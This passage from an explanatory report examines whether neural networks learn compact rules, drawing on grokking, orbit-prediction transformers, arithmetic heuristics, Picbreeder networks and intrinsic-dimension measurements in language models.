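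| Mehendale and Chopra, simpler networks | Effective rank | From about 6,400 steps after the 95% mark |
| Truong | Effective rank of the first layer | For 10,000 steps or more after the jump |

Most of these results fit Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the rule forms first and the network then loses what it no longer needs. But a network can also generalise without narrowing much. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler networks, reproducing the outputs to within 10% still took about 122 of 128 directions some time after the jump. Keeping nearly all the right answers took only 65, compared with about 110 at the jump, because the outputs now favoured the right answers by a wider margin and could change more before an answer flipped.

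### Does simplification cause generalisation?

Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains this as a competition between two solutions. The memorising circuit is quick to learn, but the generalising one is more efficient, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size. The paper therefore predicted, and its experiments confirmed, that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising after further training on a small enough set of examples.

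The argument resembles MDL, and we can compare it with Nanda and colleagues' results for other moduli, all with the same weight decay.

| Modulus | Share of sums in training | Bits needed to memorise them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 4,800 | Never generalised |
| 113 | 30% | 26,000 | Grokked |
| 401 | 10% | 139,000 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 30% | 417,000 | Generalised immediately |

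Three of the rows fit the idea that a longer table favours the rule, but the third row doesn't. Its network memorised five times as many bits as the one that grokked and still didn't learn the rule, so the length of the table can't be the whole explanation. Efficiency in this theory also depends on the size of the weights, but small weights don't guarantee a short description because, as DeMoss and colleagues point out, they can still contain a lot of fine detail.

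Mehendale and Chopra tested whether low rank causes grokking by limiting the rank of one weight matrix from the start of training. If it did, the limit should have made grokking happen earlier. Building the matrix from two parts, as they did, itself changes the timing, so they compared each limited network with one built the same way but without the limit. Limiting a middle layer to 32 directions, well above the 13 or so that the solution needs, left the average timing about the same. Tighter limits made grokking later and less reliable, and limits on the first layer prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

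Their simpler networks also generalised without weight decay, at about the same time as with it. The later fall in effective rank was largest without it. But *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found that stronger weight decay generally sped up grokking across 384 combinations of settings. Doubling the weight decay cut the time to grok by about a third, while doubling the amount of data cut it by about three-quarters.

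These experiments show that forcing low rank early doesn't help, perhaps because a network needs spare directions while it holds both the memorising solution and the general one. They don't rule out an effect from a gradual preference for simpler solutions, and the return to memorising on small data sets is good evidence for one. Nobody has yet shown that shortening a network's description makes it generalise.

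### A bias towards simple functions

Networks may favour simple rules even before training. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that answer true or false for each of the 128 possible settings of seven binary inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, so picking them at random with equal probability would almost never produce the same one twice. But networks with random weights produced functions with simple, regular outputs far more often than complicated ones. When the researchers chose starting weights that weakened this bias, the trained networks generalised less well on simple functions.

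The bias towards simplicity resembles Solomonoff's rule of giving shorter programs higher prior probability, and it helps explain how networks with more parameters than training examples can generalise. But what counts as simple depends on the kind of network. For example, modular addition can be written in one line of Python, but the transformers memorised thousands of sums before they learned the rule.

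### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu ran the opposite experiment, minimising description length to see whether a general rule would appear. Their system, CompressARC, attempts the coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a small network from random weights on that puzzle alone. Training reduces an estimate of the bits needed to reproduce the puzzle's known grids, using a form of variational code. The network also fills in the missing answer, which the objective doesn't score. The hope is that a short description of the known grids will contain the rule and so produce the right answer. CompressARC solved about 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set.

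That score is far from the best on these puzzles, but the system had seen no other puzzles in training, so it couldn't have recalled a rule from them. This provides more direct evidence than grokking does that searching for a short description can lead to a rule that works on a new case. However, the designers supplied some of the knowledge by building the network to treat all colours alike and to handle rotated and mirrored grids in the same way, which makes many of the puzzles' rules short to describe.

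### Principled understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz use grokking to introduce an account of understanding in language models. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model claimed to be the bridge.
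- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them.

Only principled understanding requires a shorter description. A network can gain concepts and facts while its description grows, as happens when it learns a million birthdays. The modular-addition network is an unusually clear example of principled understanding because researchers identified the circuit and watched the memorised answers disappear.

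Grokking is weaker evidence about language models, because in these experiments a single circuit solves the whole task and the network trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. A language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes that grokking is clearest in small algorithmic tasks, and that nobody knows whether it is universal with natural data.

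A model may have learned a general rule even if its complexity never fell. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network repeatedly on the same 700 five-digit sums, it grokked, meaning that it memorised the examples first and learned to generalise later. When they gave it fresh sums at every step, it learned to add without a separate stage of memorising. A language model could likewise learn a rule directly, and with no memorised answers to discard, there would be no fall in complexity to measure.

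Even if a language model replaced a table with a general rule, the change would be hard to detect in the model's total description length. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with eight billion weights can store 29 billion bits, so replacing the entire 87,000-bit table would free about 0.0003% of that capacity. Researchers therefore have to look for individual circuits.

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion weights represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining the angles, much as the small transformer does. This supports the idea that a language model can contain a compact circuit for arithmetic. But they didn't show that the circuit had replaced memorised sums, and other studies have found that models add using many separate rules of thumb.

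Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou (2025) looked for the transition itself in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on groups of training examples levelled off, their routes through the subnetworks became simpler and more alike, and performance on related tests improved. This is closer to grokking, but simpler routes don't show that the model found a rule or that its weights had a shorter description.

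Beckmann and Queloz expect such circuits to coexist with memorised text and shallow shortcuts. Freeborn argues that neural networks often understand, but he leaves out language models because we would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The evidence so far makes principled understanding plausible for particular skills, such as adding small numbers. The case would be stronger if researchers identified the facts a language model had memorised early in training, and then showed that the model had come to rely on a circuit and no longer needed those facts.

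## Can a model predict well without compact rules?

The networks that learned modular addition ended up with a short rule, but a low loss doesn't guarantee one. Training reduces the data code length, L(D|M), but doesn't directly penalize the model code length, L(M). To test whether networks that learn to predict well also learn compact rules, researchers need a domain with a known short rule that a network could predict well without learning. Planetary orbits are a good choice, because Kepler could predict them decades before Newton published the law of gravity.

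### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals, a week apart in about half of the systems and six months apart in the rest, and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

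The researchers then tested whether the network would use Newton's variables when it learned something new. They call their method an inductive bias probe, where "inductive bias" means the guesses a learner tends to make when its examples don't determine the answer.

1. They invented 100 small tasks. In each one, the right output depended in a simple way on a planet's Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
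2. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task, using 100 examples.
3. They checked which new inputs received similar outputs across the tasks, and compared the pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly.

If the network organised orbits by their Newtonian state, it would produce similar outputs for orbits in similar states. It often didn't, and it also produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

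The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of gravity in about 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. All five formulas were wrong, and three left out distance altogether. When the researchers applied the same method to the oracle's answers, it found Newton's law every time.

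This oracle found the two stored examples with the most similar states and based its answer on them, so it contained no law either. A network could therefore pass the test with a long list of examples, as long as it sorted them by the right variables. Failing the test is evidence that a network doesn't use Newton's variables, but passing it wouldn't show that the network had a compact rule.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so even Newton couldn't have worked out the force on such a planet from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues made the test fairer by revealing the force at two moments in each test system. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. It did no better, and its answers implied a force that falls exponentially with distance and doesn't depend on one of the masses.

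Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting the next move requires only the information that determines which moves are legal, and a network that drops the rest may even have a shorter description.

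The Othello results also show that a network can do badly on the probe and still have learned a lot. Training on moves barely changed how consistently the transformer treated identical boards alike (0.70, against 0.71 without that training, where 1 is perfect). But when the transformer learned to tell which player had more pieces, training on moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%.

### Did the test erase the physics?

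Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network had learned about gravity and that the extra training destroyed the evidence. They repeated the experiment with the network's weights frozen, training only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On new systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full retraining on the force task, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed.

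They blame the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. The retrained network lost some of its information about speed and distance but kept its information about mass. This may explain the poor results on our own solar system. It doesn't explain the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after retraining on thousands of systems whose stars had different masses.

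The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe is also only approximate. It contains 1/*r*² plus a term that Newton's law doesn't have.

### Recovering the law by changing the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a transformer to represent force accurately by changing how it was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so their network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They used the coordinates themselves instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network would learn to handle its own errors.

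They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use and measured how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from it.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction of later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. With two, it has to work more like Newton. If the time between positions is a short interval Δ*t*, then

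next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. Everything else comes from gravity, so a network that predicts well from two positions must compute something very close to the force.

The researchers chose the restriction to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, so the restriction itself supplies much of the answer. It also works only because every orbit in their data had the same central mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star attracts it. In Vafa and colleagues' systems, where the stars differ, a network would need at least a third position.

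Liu and colleagues found that the Newtonian network predicted less accurately than the Keplerian one, which is their most important result for description length. They explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two positions. Anyone choosing between these networks by L(D|M) alone would therefore choose the Keplerian one.

But Kepler's method is compact too. With the star at one focus, three numbers fix the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse. A network without Newton's law may therefore still have a short rule for orbits. Vafa and colleagues showed that their network didn't apply one law of force to new tasks, but not that its predictions of positions depended on a long list of special cases.

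The results also weaken Internò and colleagues' argument. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could read the force at least that well from the network that fitted ellipses. So being able to read the force from a network doesn't show that the network predicts by calculating it.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the division into bins and had only partial success. They measured how closely the predicted direction of the force matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best of nine designs raised the score from 0.337 to 0.544. That design recorded positions relative to the star, and its training encouraged the network's internal representation of a planet to change in step with the planet's movement. The comparison used one training run per design.

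Their other results show that a model can predict positions more accurately while following the physics less closely. Adding a component that compares pairs of bodies cut the average squared error in position by about two-thirds, but angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, drifted about a third more in the predicted orbits.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models may do arithmetic without a single general rule. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and three colleagues examined how several models, including Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions. They found a small set of neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern, such as the answer falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. They called the result a "bag of heuristics". Vafa and colleagues cite this work and a similar finding about an Othello network to support their own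 conclusions.

A few such rules can together give exact answers. For 48 + 27, suppose one group of neurons favours answers from 70 to 79 and another favours answers ending in 5. Only 75 fits both. A list of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 takes about 76,000 bits, while a table of last digits has 100 entries and takes about 330 bits. The table and a rough way of estimating the total can replace the list, and together they are a small fraction of its length.

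A bag of heuristics can therefore compress a great deal, and it may be hard to distinguish from a rule. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark found circular representations of numbers in language models. A circle that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit, so researchers might describe it as either part of an algorithm or a heuristic.

The difference appears with longer numbers. For two five-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within about five of a total that may exceed 100,000, so the model would need further rules for the middle digits. The method taught in schools works for numbers of any length without getting longer.

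### The same picture from two networks

With orbits and sums, we can at least look for new cases where two methods give different answers. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks that gave almost the same output on every case there was. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, and so draws a picture.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made random changes to the networks that generated them. Over many rounds, this produced recognisable pictures, including a skull and a butterfly. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures.

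Kumar and colleagues compared the networks in two ways. First, they drew each neuron's activity as a picture, since every neuron also has a value at every point. These pictures showed orderly parts and symmetries in the Picbreeder networks but looked like a jumble in the trained networks. Second, they changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. A single weight could open and close the mouth of the Picbreeder skull, while similar changes to the trained version distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. They call the trained networks' kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation".

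One network can draw a symmetrical face by computing half of it and mirroring that half, while another fits the left and right sides separately. The finished picture doesn't reveal this difference because it shows only what a network does with its current weights. L(D|M) is about the same for both networks, but the first can have a smaller L(M) because it describes each feature once.

This is clear evidence that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation. But the researchers judged that organisation by inspection and didn't calculate L(M) in bits. The comparison also favours Picbreeder, because its users had no fixed target and could keep whatever a network drew well, whereas the trained networks had to copy pictures that other networks had found. The networks were tiny too, so extending the result to large language models is conjecture.

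### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet his conditions for understanding, but in a fragmented way. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that their understanding falls short of the scientific ideal in three respects.

- It is *symbolically misaligned*, which means that the network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject. An orbit network might have no separate quantity for distance, for example.
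- It is *not explicitly reductive*, because the network doesn't derive what it knows from something more basic. Kepler had to accept ellipses as a fact, while Newton derived them from his law of gravity.
- It is *only weakly unifying*, because many rules that each work in a limited range do the job of a few general principles.

Freeborn supports the hypothesis with four case studies. He chose well-defined subjects from areas such as geometry, algebra and games to make it clear what the network is supposed to understand. Two of the cases use transformers, and one of those involves highly structured language.

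In a simpler illustration of misalignment from the same paper, Freeborn trained a network with 697 weights to reproduce a landscape with a central peak, ripples and a crater. The formula for the landscape fits in about 75 characters, or 600 bits, while the weights take about 22,000 bits at 32 bits each. The network approximates the landscape with many flat pieces joined at their edges, and no single piece represents the peak or the crater. The fit is close within the training region, but far outside it the network's surface must continue in straight lines, while the formula's ripples go on forever.

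He also cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. "Copy the input" is about as short as a rule can be, and it fitted all the training data, but training didn't find it.

The hypothesis fits the evidence on orbits, arithmetic and pictures, and it explains how a network can do impressively on some inputs and fail badly on similar ones. But it is hard to refute. Under the hypothesis, networks *often* understand and are *rarely* fully general, so neither a brittle network nor an occasional general one would count against it. Most people's understanding of most subjects is fragmentary too. Like Queloz and Beckmann's idea of "opaque understanding", the hypothesis describes a pattern without specifying how many bits the fragments take.

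### When fragments are the best description

A collection of narrow rules can compress data better than one general rule. Suppose we have to describe 1,000 cases, each with one of ten possible outcomes. One general rule takes 200 bits but gets 400 cases wrong. Identifying those cases takes about 970 bits, and giving their correct outcomes takes about 1,270, so the total is roughly 2,440 bits. If 50 narrow rules of 40 bits each cover every case correctly, they take only 2,000 bits, which makes them the better description under MDL. Much of what language models learn, such as spelling, etiquette and local customs, may also be best described by narrow rules. The argument doesn't apply to gravity or addition, where we know that a short rule covers every case.

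A short rule may also take more steps in sequence than a model can perform before it produces an answer. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits this number. Adding 999,999 + 1 by the method taught in schools takes six carries, one after another. Numbers with a few hundred digits could need more carries than the model has layers. Some methods need fewer steps in sequence, but they are harder to describe and perhaps harder to learn.

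Orbits raise the same difficulty. A planet at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun takes about 60 days to orbit it. Vafa and colleagues' simulations allowed such planets, and with positions six months apart, one would complete about three orbits between observations. Calculating that motion by applying Newton's law over short intervals would take hundreds of steps, and the network had 12 layers. A rule that moves the planet directly along its ellipse would be much more practical. A language model that writes out its working can take more steps, because each new token gives it another pass through its layers.

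Most of this evidence also comes from small or older systems. The orbit networks were not trained on physics textbooks. Language models have been, and they can state Newton's law or write a program that applies it. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining values. The answers were mostly poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and it partly measured whether the models could guess what the numbers meant. More capable models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

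### What would decide between these readings?

The most informative test would measure how a network's description grows as the network has to cover more cases. Researchers could train networks to add numbers of up to five digits, then ten, then twenty, and look for the shortest program that reproduces what each network does. If the networks have a general rule, the program should stay about the same length. If they depend on narrow rules, it should keep growing. A long program might just mean that nobody had found a shorter one, so the researchers would also have to test each network on longer numbers than it had trained on. A general rule would still work on those numbers, while a collection of narrow rules should fail.

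Researchers could test whether slowness is the obstacle by giving the same network more layers or letting it write out its steps. If the program then stopped growing and the network succeeded on longer numbers, the short rule was learnable but needed more computing steps than the original network had. If nothing changed, the limit on computing steps wasn't what kept the network from finding the rule.

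Settling the dispute about orbits requires an experiment on the network's internal activity. Researchers could change only the part of the activity from which a probe reads the force, then check the next predicted position. If doubling the force there doubled the planet's deviation from a straight line, the network would be using Newton's law to predict. If the prediction hardly changed, the network would not be using the force, even though a probe can calculate it from the network's activity.

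## What does the number of dimensions used in each layer show?

Researchers use a probe to look in a network's activity for a quantity they have already chosen, such as force. They can also measure the overall shape of the activity without choosing a quantity first. After each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, or a point in a space that often has 4,096 dimensions. Thousands of passages produce a cloud of points at every layer, and these clouds usually vary in only a few tens of independent ways. Many researchers describe this as compression. If it is compression in the sense used in this report, a layer that uses fewer dimensions should have a shorter description.

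### A rolled-up sheet

A point on a sheet of paper rolled into a loose spiral has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. The sheet's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe its points locally, is therefore 2. This is unrelated to the number of coordinates training needs in a random subspace, which concerns the weights.

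Effective rank counts only straight directions, so it can differ from intrinsic dimension. The rolled sheet curves through all three dimensions of the room, so its effective rank can be close to 3. The two measures can differ much more in the network that learned modular addition, which places each number on five circles. As the number increases, its position traces a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. But each circle takes up two straight directions, so if the circles are equally large, the effective rank is 10. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that such measures need not agree.

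### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the second distance divided by the first. If the points are spread evenly around there, the probability that the ratio exceeds μ is

μ^−*d*,

where *d* is the intrinsic dimension. On a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first half of the time. On a flat sheet this happens a quarter of the time, and in ten dimensions about once in a thousand. In many dimensions, then, the two neighbours are almost equally far away. Packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances and leaves the ratio alone, so the method doesn't need to know how dense the points are.

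Given the ratios for N points, the value of *d* that makes them most probable is

*d* = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + ... + ln μ_N).

Here are two sets of five invented ratios.

| Ratios | Sum of logarithms | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9, 3.0 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.01, 1.03, 1.04, 1.07, 1.12 | 0.26 | 19 |

One isolated point can distort the estimate. If the last ratio in the first row were 12 instead of 3, the estimate would fall to 1.3. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of ratios instead of using this formula, and they discard the largest tenth of the ratios. On one 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, discarding those ratios raised the estimate from 6 to 22. For 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet, they estimated 2.01 dimensions.

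The estimated number of dimensions also depends on how closely we look. A sheet of paper has a thickness that matters to a mite but not to an ant. Facco and colleagues imitated this thickness by adding a little noise in 20 other directions to points on a flat sheet. With about 1,000 points, the estimate settled at 2. With many more, neighbouring points were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose. With only a few points, it fell towards 1, since any two points lie on a line. They therefore look for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays steady, and take that value as the number of "soft" directions, those in which the data vary appreciably.

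A later method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, so researchers can change the scale without discarding points. Neither method gives a reliable absolute count when the true dimension is high. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual estimators then give values far too low.

### A peak in the middle layers

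The first detailed profiles of large transformers came from models trained on proteins and images. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* that the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell. In three protein models it peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, with higher peaks in larger models, and then dropped to between 5 and 7. In three versions of iGPT it peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22. The layers at the low point after the peak were the best for identifying what an image showed or which proteins were distantly related. This looks like compression in the ordinary sense, with the model discarding detail and keeping the meaning.

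Language models showed a different pattern. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave each model 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed text collection, and recorded the representation of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole passage. The dimension of these representations was high from about layer 6 or 7 until about layer 20 in four of the models, and from about layer 17 to 23 in OPT. Most of the models also had a second, lower peak near the end.

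The researchers trained probes on each layer. Before the peak, the probes could recover superficial facts such as sentence length. During the peak they got worse at this, but came close to their best performance at detecting two swapped words, a word that didn't fit the meaning, or two clauses in the wrong order. Simple classifiers for film reviews and abusive comments were also most accurate there. Passages that were neighbours at one model's peak tended to be neighbours at another's, so the models seem to have learned similar representations.

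Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaning where the dimension was low, while Cheng and colleagues found it first where the dimension was high. These findings only partly conflict, because the probes in language models stayed accurate after the peak in dimension. The methods also differ. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens and judged each layer by whether neighbouring points belonged to the same class, which favours layers that have dropped everything except the class. A trained probe can pick out one feature among many, so a layer can keep the others without lowering its score.

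### Shuffled text and training

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into passages, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was also absent in untrained models. Across published snapshots from Pythia's training, the dimension rose in all layers and the peak became sharper, so learning added dimensions.

The peak may also be related to how well a model predicts. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, surprisal was lower when the peak came earlier (a correlation of 0.65). Surprisal was also lower when the peak was higher, but that correlation was only −0.46 and could be due to chance. The first result is also weak evidence, because there were only five models, and OPT, the only one with a late peak, may alone account for much of the correlation.

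Further training and examples in the prompt mainly affect the second half of the network. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compared models given different numbers of worked examples with models trained further on the task. Their dimension profiles were similar in the early layers but differed from the middle onwards. The dimension was lower where late layers grouped questions by the letter of the answer. This makes sense, because a model about to output "B" no longer needs most of the information about the question.

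### Dimension and surprisal

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) had earlier found the opposite relation between dimension and prediction in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, which compared texts instead of models. They ran three OPT models on many datasets, including tweets, news and program code, and took the highest dimension in any layer. Texts with a higher dimension had higher perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. The correlation was 0.51 for the largest model and 0.66 for the smallest. The models were also easier to adapt to low-dimensional texts. For the largest model, the correlation between dimension and perplexity after further training was 0.73.

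Both findings can be true. A given model may use more dimensions for a harder text, while a better model may represent more about the same text. Similarly, an expert may write longer notes on a chess game than a beginner, though both write more about a complicated game than a simple one.

The results on scrambled text are harder to reconcile. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that permuting the tokens within each passage raised the dimension slightly, whereas the later study found that shuffling lowered it. The difference in shuffling method may explain part of the disagreement. A scrambled passage about whales still contains words about whales, so the passages still differ in topic. If the words come from anywhere in the corpus, every passage is much the same mixture. But the studies also used different estimators and passage lengths, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.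 Until someone tests these differences separately, the low dimension of shuffled text is only moderate evidence that the peak depends on grammar and meaning.

The datasets included scrambled and random text, which had both high perplexity and high dimension and may have strengthened the correlation between the two. Dimension was also higher for texts with a larger vocabulary, although vocabulary size didn't predict perplexity.

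### Sentences that differ in one respect

Experiments with matched sentences avoid some of these problems. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs such as "The blacksmith is babbling *and* the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling *that* the politicians are doubting". The words are almost the same, but in the second version each clause after the first is part of the one before. Their main test joined four clauses in this way.

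The nested version had a higher dimension in all six models, and the difference usually began at or just before the layers where the dimension of ordinary text peaks. Two other contrasts gave less consistent results. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher dimension than sentences with the clause at the end, but only in the earlier layers. In four of the models, they had a lower dimension in later layers. Sentences with an ambiguous clause tended to have a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones.

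Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four models, removing a layer around the usual peak changed the predictions for nested sentences especially often. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation would, that those layers do something important for nesting. It doesn't show that they need many dimensions to do it, because removing a layer also removes everything else it does.

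According to *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Jin Hwa Lee and four colleagues found in 2025 that intrinsic dimension tracked compositional meaning during training, while linear measures of dimension tracked more superficial properties of the text. Compositional meaning is the way a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and how they combine. If the finding holds up, the choice between the two kinds of measure affects both the number of dimensions and the conclusion drawn from it.

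### What do the estimates measure?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that none of these profiles show the true intrinsic dimension. Each layer of an ordinary network can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor. They prove that such a layer can preserve or lower the dimension of its input but can't raise it, just as stretching and folding a sheet can't turn it into a solid block. For language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer, because there are only countably many finite passages and a countable set of separate points has dimension zero.

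Schulte and Rügamer explain the rising estimates by suggesting that points move apart in the early layers, with near and far neighbours receding by similar amounts. The ratios of their distances then approach 1, so the estimators give higher values. The profiles closely match a measure of entropy that is high when the points vary about equally in many straight directions and low when most of the variation lies in a few. Skean and colleagues found in 2025 that such entropy measures follow distinct patterns across the layers of several types of network. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension profiles also show how widely the variation is spread.

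The proof is right about the true dimension, but the true dimension depends on arbitrarily small distances, which nobody measures. Suppose a sheet of paper is a tenth of a millimetre thick and we sample points about a centimetre apart. We will estimate two dimensions. If a layer stretches the thickness a thousandfold, to ten centimetres, we will estimate three. This is consistent with the theorem because the true dimension was three all along, but the thickness, which was too small to notice, now matters as much as the other directions. We can therefore use estimates at a fixed scale to find how many directions matter at that scale, which is what Facco and colleagues wanted to know.

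The scale can also change what a comparison measures. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in almost every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. The sample had over 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

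A word's representations in different contexts cluster together, so the estimate depends on how many examples each word has. With 10,000 examples and *n* different words, each word has 10,000/*n* examples. If the estimator uses 128 neighbours and each word has 400 examples, all the neighbours can be the same word, and the estimate measures how much that word's representation varies with context. If each word has only four examples, nearly all the neighbours are other words, and the estimate reflects how the words are arranged. The first comparison was therefore mostly between the variation within each preposition and the variation between nouns. Osman and colleagues predicted that the switch would happen at 10,000/128, or about 78 words, and found it where they predicted in eight models and at other scales.

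The peak in the middle layers appeared at every scale tested, so this effect doesn't produce it. A second, sharper peak near the end appeared to be an artefact when the number of words was close to the switch. The matched sentences about the blacksmith are also fairly safe from this effect, because both versions end in the same words.

### Why would richer processing need more dimensions?

In language models, the dimension rises before it falls, although we might expect it to fall from the start if understanding a passage means compressing it. Part of the rise comes from measuring the dimension at the last token. Before the first layer, that token's representation depends only on the token itself (and in some models its position), so all passages ending in "the" look alike. The following layers add information from the earlier words, so the dimension has to rise before it can fall. This can't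 be the whole explanation, because a shuffled passage has just as many earlier words, yet its dimension stayed low in the later study. Valeriani and colleagues also found a peak even though they averaged over all the tokens.

They suggest that the expansion makes later steps easier. If a page has red dots inside a circle and blue dots outside it, no straight line separates the two colours. If we lift every dot by the square of its distance from the circle's centre, the page becomes a bowl, and a flat cut can separate the red dots below from the blue ones above. The bowl's intrinsic dimension is still 2, but its linear dimension is 3 because it doesn't fit in a flat plane. This explanation therefore accounts more directly for a rise in linear measures than for a rise in intrinsic dimension, and it fits Schulte and Rügamer's reading of the profiles.

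A third explanation is that understanding a passage means noticing more about it. Someone who understands the nested sentence knows what the blacksmith is babbling about, a fact missing from the version with "and". The grammatical rule that supplies this fact is short, but a model that applies it has one more feature to represent. A model that ignored the rule would need fewer dimensions and would understand less. The number of dimensions can fall in later layers, once the model has used these features and needs only the information relevant to predicting the next token.

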